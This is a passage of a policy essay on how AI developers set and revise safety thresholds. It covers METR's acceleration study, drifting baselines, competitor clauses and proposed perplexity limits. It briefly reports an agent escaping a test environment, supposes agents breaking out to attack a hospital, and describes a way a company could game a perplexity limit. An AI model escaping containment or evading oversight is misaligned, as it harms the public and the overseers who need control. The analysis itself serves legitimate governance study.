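Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a description of exactly which uses of AI speed up research would be useful to a competitor. But the redactions also cover the evidence that the public would most want to see. METR did not endorse the reasoning and said that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

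METR is fairly well placed to be trusted. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. But it depends on those companies for access, and no second group has checked its reading of the private data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic for allowing the study at all and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. His commentary on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of that report but had not.

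Unreleased models explain part of the disagreement about whether anything has changed. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's published estimates went from at least 1.5 in one system card to about 1.7 in another, and that METR then estimated 1.9 after including recent internal models. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. The newer internal models make a lasting change look more likely, but outsiders could not have known that without METR's study.

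The last part of Anthropic's definition, that the acceleration should seem likely to grow, is the least settled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot tell how thoroughly METR searched or what it considered.

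### Measuring pace without a baseline

Later reports have not resolved the question. On November 20, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. This adds uncertainty about the current pace as well as the baseline.

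Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other measurements, and gives figures for how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. A company can record the share of research done by AI as it happens, and does not need to estimate what progress would have been without AI. But a company could hand over most of its routine work to AI and see little change in its overall pace, so this share cannot replace the threshold by itself.

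OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit that needs no baseline. It is based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would agree on a series of loss levels and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan supports shared measures of pace and considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit while its models became much better at AI research.

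## How thresholds can drift toward industry practice

Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress uses a past pace as its baseline. Many release decisions use a much more recent baseline, the AI models people can already get, and treat a new model as acceptable if it adds little to the risk from those models. Once the company releases the new model, it becomes part of the baseline, and the next model only has to add little to the new total.

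### How small increases add up

If a company allows each release to pose up to 10% more risk than the one before, the permitted risk after ten releases is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the starting level. If it instead compared every release with the original baseline, the limit would stay at 1.1 times the starting level. Ten releases could take only a year if five companies each release two models a year and compare them with the latest model on the market.

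The increases can also add up without compounding. In the crossword example, the newspaper accepts one extra stolen prize a year. If each new chatbot lets cheats win half a prize more per year than the last one, every release passes. After ten releases, the newspaper is losing five more prizes a year than it did at the start.

In these examples, the limit rises only because risk is rising, without anyone breaking a rule or hiding a result. If every release were safer than the last, the same rolling comparison would make the limit stricter, which is roughly what happened with lead in American children.

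### Moving limits in medicine

Lead damages children's developing brains, and *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value* (Ruckart, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports no known safe level in blood. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) therefore sets its reference value at the 97.5th percentile of blood lead in American children aged one to five. The value was 5 micrograms per decilitre in 2012, and the CDC lowered it to 3.5 in 2021. *Evolving from Reactive to Proactive Medicine* lists earlier guidelines that were far higher: 60 in the 1960s, 30 from 1970, 25 from 1985 and 10 from 1991.

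*Blood Lead Levels in Children Aged 1–5 Years* (Wheeler and Brown, 2013) calculated from 2007–2010 surveys that 2.6% of young children, or about 535,000, had levels of 5 or more. Exposure then fell, and the reference value fell too. The same rule would have raised the value if exposure had risen. If every child's blood lead doubled, the 97.5th percentile would also double, and doctors would flag the same 2.5% of children even though every child would be worse off.

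The reference value also varies by country. *Blood lead levels in children and soil lead contamination* gives Germany's values for children aged three to ten as 1.9 micrograms per decilitre for girls and 2.2 for boys, both set at the 95th percentile. A level of 2.5 does a four-year-old girl the same harm in Germany as in the United States, but it is above the German value and below the American one.

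Researchers disagreed about whether doctors should act on the lower American value. Paulson and Brown (2019), in *The CDC blood lead reference value for children*, argued that using it to guide care would put practitioners in an "untenable position". Gottesfeld and Cory-Slechta (2019), in *Letter to the editor re*, took this to mean that doctors have no prescribed treatment at such levels. They replied that parents still need to know when a child's exposure is unusually high, and that the value helps officials decide which communities to help first. A percentile can identify the most exposed children, but it can't show that the rest are safe. Similarly, showing that an AI model is typical among its peers doesn't show that it is safe, and AI abilities, unlike children's lead levels, are rising.

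Laboratories face a similar choice when they decide how accurate a test must be. At a 2014 conference in Milan, the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine set out three models for justifying a standard. The first is based on how measurement errors affect patients. The second is based on biological variation, the natural fluctuation of a substance in the body, because an error much smaller than that fluctuation will seldom mislead a doctor. The third is based on the state of the art, which *Minimum requirements for the estimation of measurement uncertainty* defines as the best performance technically achievable. *Internal quality control* treats evidence from patients as the ideal and says the conference accepted the state of the art for substances that have no data on biological variation or whose levels the body regulates only weakly.

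The state of the art is the easiest of the three to measure, but the best available instrument may still be too inaccurate for patients. According to *External quality control in laboratory medicine*, the share of programmes checking laboratories' work that used it fell from 56% in 1996 to 38% in 2017, while the share using biological variation rose from 19% to 42%. Standards based on patient outcomes are still rare. *Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainty in Clinical Chemistry* covers more than a dozen routine blood tests and has outcome-based standards for only two, cholesterol and glucose. Such a standard would have been appropriate for some of the others, but nobody had published the data.

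*Analytical Sigma metrics* describes a drawback of stricter standards. Targets based on biological variation may be so tight that no method on the market can meet them, so they are useful only as goals for the next generation of instruments. Nuclear limits would create the same problem for AI developers, who could not show that they met them. A developer could keep such a limit as a goal and admit that its working threshold is based on what the industry can currently do. Many AI policies do not make clear which kind of justification a threshold has.

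Medical thresholds have also moved in ways that suited an industry. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan et al., 2013) examined 16 publications in which expert panels reviewed the definitions of common conditions such as high blood pressure. Ten proposed widening a definition, one proposed narrowing it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. None rigorously assessed the harm that a wider definition might do. On the 14 panels that disclosed their members' interests, an average of 75% of members had ties to industry.

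The study could not show that these ties caused the changes, and some of the wider definitions may have been right. Drug companies gain when a lower threshold turns more people into patients, whereas AI companies gain when a higher threshold leaves more models unrestricted. AI companies also have more direct control, because they write the thresholds themselves.

### What the policies allow when a rival is careless

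OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

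This clause leaves the High and Critical levels in place and changes only what OpenAI does about them. The last condition is easy to meet because it depends on the least careful developer. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could satisfy that condition with filters that stopped 45%. The condition on overall risk would probably rule this out, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself.

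Another passage in the framework lets OpenAI take competitors' models into account without meeting any of these conditions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, decides whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, and one factor it considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. A careless rival could therefore affect an ordinary release decision without OpenAI having to announce it.

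Anthropic has twice changed how its safety policy accounts for competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found that the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Until February 2026, it started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts with less demanding safeguards and adds stronger ones if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have them too.

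The condition about competitors is hard to meet. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety, delaying development if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, so a single such competitor that can't make those arguments releases Anthropic from the promise. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything.

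Anthropic also restricts its use of marginal-risk arguments. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its contribution is small, it must publish extra analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected the decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules are stricter than OpenAI's, but they apply only after Anthropic itself has concluded that the risk is high.

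Meta's 2025 framework bases its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which depends on what other models can do. Once two models could enable it, neither would be unique. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons uses a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. However, in the February 2025 version of its framework, the company said that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

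The European Union's Code of Practice permits a narrower comparison, in which a developer may do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In general, the reference model must have been found acceptable in a full risk assessment, and the new model must not score higher on relevant tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. Because the rule allows no increase in risk, the last model in a chain of ten should be about as risky as the first. However, models that were on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as references, so any excessive risk in those models could carry over to new ones.

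### Three ways to loosen a policy

Suppose the crossword developer's new model solves 36 clues, one more than the cut-off, and the policy requires the developer to block requests for help. The developer could still sell the same model without the block in three ways. It could move the capability threshold so that it applies only when a beginner can finish a grid in an hour instead of an evening. It could keep the threshold but weaken the response by replacing the block with a warning message. Or it could switch the test to harder clues, of which the model solves 33, and leave the cut-off at 35.

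The table sorts the main revisions that loosened or narrowed the Anthropic and OpenAI policies.

| Revision | What changed | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: early signs of autonomy no longer require stronger safeguards | Threshold | The abilities described did not call for them |
| Anthropic, October 2024: no more tests specified in advance | Test | The most accurate tests changed too often |
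| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion dropped, nuclear and radiological weapons moved to a research list | Threshold | Persuasion does not fit the definition of severe harm; nuclear work needs classified information and scarce materials |
| OpenAI, April 2025: safeguards adjustable after a rival's release | Response | A rival's release could limit what OpenAI's safeguards achieve |
| Anthropic, May 2025: security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | Response | Few employees could steal a model |
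| Anthropic, February 2026: no implied promise to pause, and strongest security measures become recommendations | Response | One company cannot keep the industry safe alone |
| Anthropic, February 2026: nuclear and radiological weapons removed | Threshold | None given |

Nothing in this record shows a company raising a weapons threshold because its rivals had already passed it. Anthropic has also kept its old cut-off on the virology test, although its recent models far exceed it. Companies have tied their responses to their rivals' conduct much more openly than they have tied their thresholds to it. Some revisions made the policies stricter. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for weapons programmes run by moderately resourced states, and in 2026 Google DeepMind added its lower "tracked" levels.

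Anthropic's October 2024 changes had the best evidence, because the company had spent a year trying to apply the old rules and could say which ones had failed. OpenAI's reasons for moving nuclear weapons to a research list are specific enough for an outside expert to check. Its reason for dropping persuasion depends on whether its definition of severe harm is sound.

The three weaker responses rest on arguments rather than observations. The one about insiders came just before the release of Claude Opus 4. To support the February 2026 changes, Anthropic described a scenario where it pauses while less careful developers continue, and conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Preparing for an expected situation can be reasonable, but Anthropic gave up its implied promise immediately when it could have said in advance what evidence about competitors would release it from that promise.

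Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place, and that the update seems to weaken only its promises for future models. This makes the drift harder to see. Users and outside testers would notice if a company switched off its filters, but nobody can see that a company has failed to build a security measure it would otherwise have added two years later.

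### Whether a lone pause helps

Anthropic argues for considering competitors because total risk depends on all developers. It argues that if one pauses while the others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace of development, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research.

Suppose three equally good chatbots each have a third of the crossword cheats as customers, and the newspaper loses 24 prizes a year to them. If one developer withdraws its chatbot and all its cheats switch to the other two, the developer loses its honest customers and the newspaper still loses 24 prizes a year.

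But the same is true of each developer. All three could correctly say that their marginal risk is zero, while together they cause the loss of 24 prizes. If every developer relies on this argument, nobody has a reason to act, however large the total becomes. This is the most serious objection to using marginal risk to decide on a release, and it applies even if every estimate is accurate.

The argument also depends on attackers switching easily to another model. If a quarter of the people who cheated with the withdrawn chatbot gave up instead of learning to use another, the newspaper would lose two fewer prizes a year, twice the increase it was willing to accept. Companies should have some evidence on this, because they can see how banned users behave on their services and whether they come back.

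The possibility of switching to another company's model matters only when someone chooses which model to misuse. A company's agents are no less likely to break out of a test environment and attack a hospital because a rival's agents might do the same, and the two risks add up. Marginal risk is therefore a poor justification for weak safeguards against sabotage or loss of control, which several of the newest thresholds cover.

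Williams and Freund give a different defence of Anthropic's change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have required very burdensome safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on its exception for competitors, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. They were more critical at first, and they still worry that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also note that a pause under the old promise would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act.

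*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that in September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a test environment. The episode shows that a leading company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. It is unclear whether the pause reduced total risk, because nobody has compared what the other companies did with what they would have done without it.

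Comparing a model with its rivals is still useful for some decisions. For example, a developer choosing between two filters needs to know which will prevent more attacks, and that depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. But the developer should not use the comparison to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a rival's abilities don't change what the model can do.

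### Baselines that stay put

The simplest way to stop a baseline from drifting is to give it a date. Anthropic does this when it compares help with new weapons to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But the date appears only as an example in a footnote, so it binds the company only loosely. Anthropic has already replaced one dated baseline. Williams and Freund record that in February 2026 its threshold for automated research referred to the progress of 2018 to 2024, and the current wording includes no years.

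A baseline fixed to a particular year becomes harder to use as time passes. Comparing a new model with 2023 models, for example, requires a control group that uses the 2023 models. But companies retire old models, search engines now add AI answers to their results, and participants may have learned laboratory techniques from a newer chatbot. By 2030, testers would have to estimate much of the comparison. Developers could prepare by keeping a few old models available to researchers and measuring now how well people do with them.

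A fixed baseline also doesn't prevent a developer from changing how it responds to evaluation results. OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021, but it could still lower its safeguards because of a rival's recent release.

### Reporting absolute risk

Anthropic promises to report the absolute risk that remains for each danger after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is limited. In the example of ten releases, readers of the last report would learn that risk was 2.6 times its original level as well as 10% higher than after the previous release.

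In practice, uncertainty could easily hide that rise. Experts' estimates vary so much that if a company consulted new experts for each report, it could conclude that risk had fallen when it had more than doubled. To detect drift, the company would have to use the same method each time, consult the same experts as far as possible, and publish the change since the first report.

Publishing a number also doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Williams and Freund expect much less reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptably high but justifies a release anyway than to a broken promise to pause.

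### Who approves a change

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. For risk reports, the trust must approve the choice of external reviewers and any report that relies heavily on marginal risk. But the board and the trust are both part of the company's own governance. In July 2026 Anthropic also reduced how many employees are guaranteed to see a fully unredacted report. The guarantee had covered everyone with regular clearance, and it now covers at least 200 people.

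California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days when they make a material change to their framework, but it gives nobody the power to refuse the change. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone, so they would want more than a published justification.

Medicine offers a more practical model. In 2017 a working group that included two of Moynihan's co-authors published a checklist for panels that want to change the definition of a disease. The checklist covers, among other things, how many people the change would affect, what prompted it, and the evidence of benefit and harm. When an AI company proposes a new threshold, an outside reviewer could ask which existing models would fall below it, and whether the company proposed it before or after seeing its latest model's results. The answers would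 not prove a motive, but the company would need a very good explanation for a change whose only effect was to clear one unreleased model.

### Common thresholds

If every developer had to stop at the same level, none could justify going further by pointing to the others. OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed common limits in November 2026.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants companies to compare models by perplexity, another way of expressing the pretraining loss described earlier. A perplexity of ten means that a model is on average as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed the principles that there should be evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and that developers should have to show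 their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

Constantin notes that the companies did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the companies later specify the numbers, but until they do, nobody can break the rule.

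A limit "relative to people" could also drift. OpenAI would let it loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. If human abilities include what people can do with AI, each generation of models raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the limit allows AI to be 20% more capable than people, and each generation of tools makes people 10% more capable. The limit then rises by 10% with each generation and reaches 2.6 times its starting level after ten. OpenAI could avoid this by comparing AI with people working without AI, or with people at a fixed date.

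A fixed perplexity limit would not drift in this way, but models can become much more capable without reaching it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would probably have stopped the larger GPT-4.5 while allowing nearly all the other progress of those years.

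According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's response, a limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also look for better training methods to use as soon as the limit rose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this build-up of unused progress an overhang. Someone could steal the new methods, or a company could catch up very quickly once it was free to use them.

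Larsen and colleagues also show how a company might cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think companies could add further measures later, including limits on progress in training methods.

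In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), suggests legislation that would set common limits for AI developers. It would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Amodei now thinks that developers need to slow down, but still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

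A legal limit would stop a company from loosening its own threshold shortly before a release, which neither a dated baseline nor a published risk estimate can do. Companies could still lobby for a higher limit, and they would have the most data and money in that debate. Legislators could make this harder by specifying in the law what evidence would justify raising the limit, and by giving the decision to a body with no stake in the next model.
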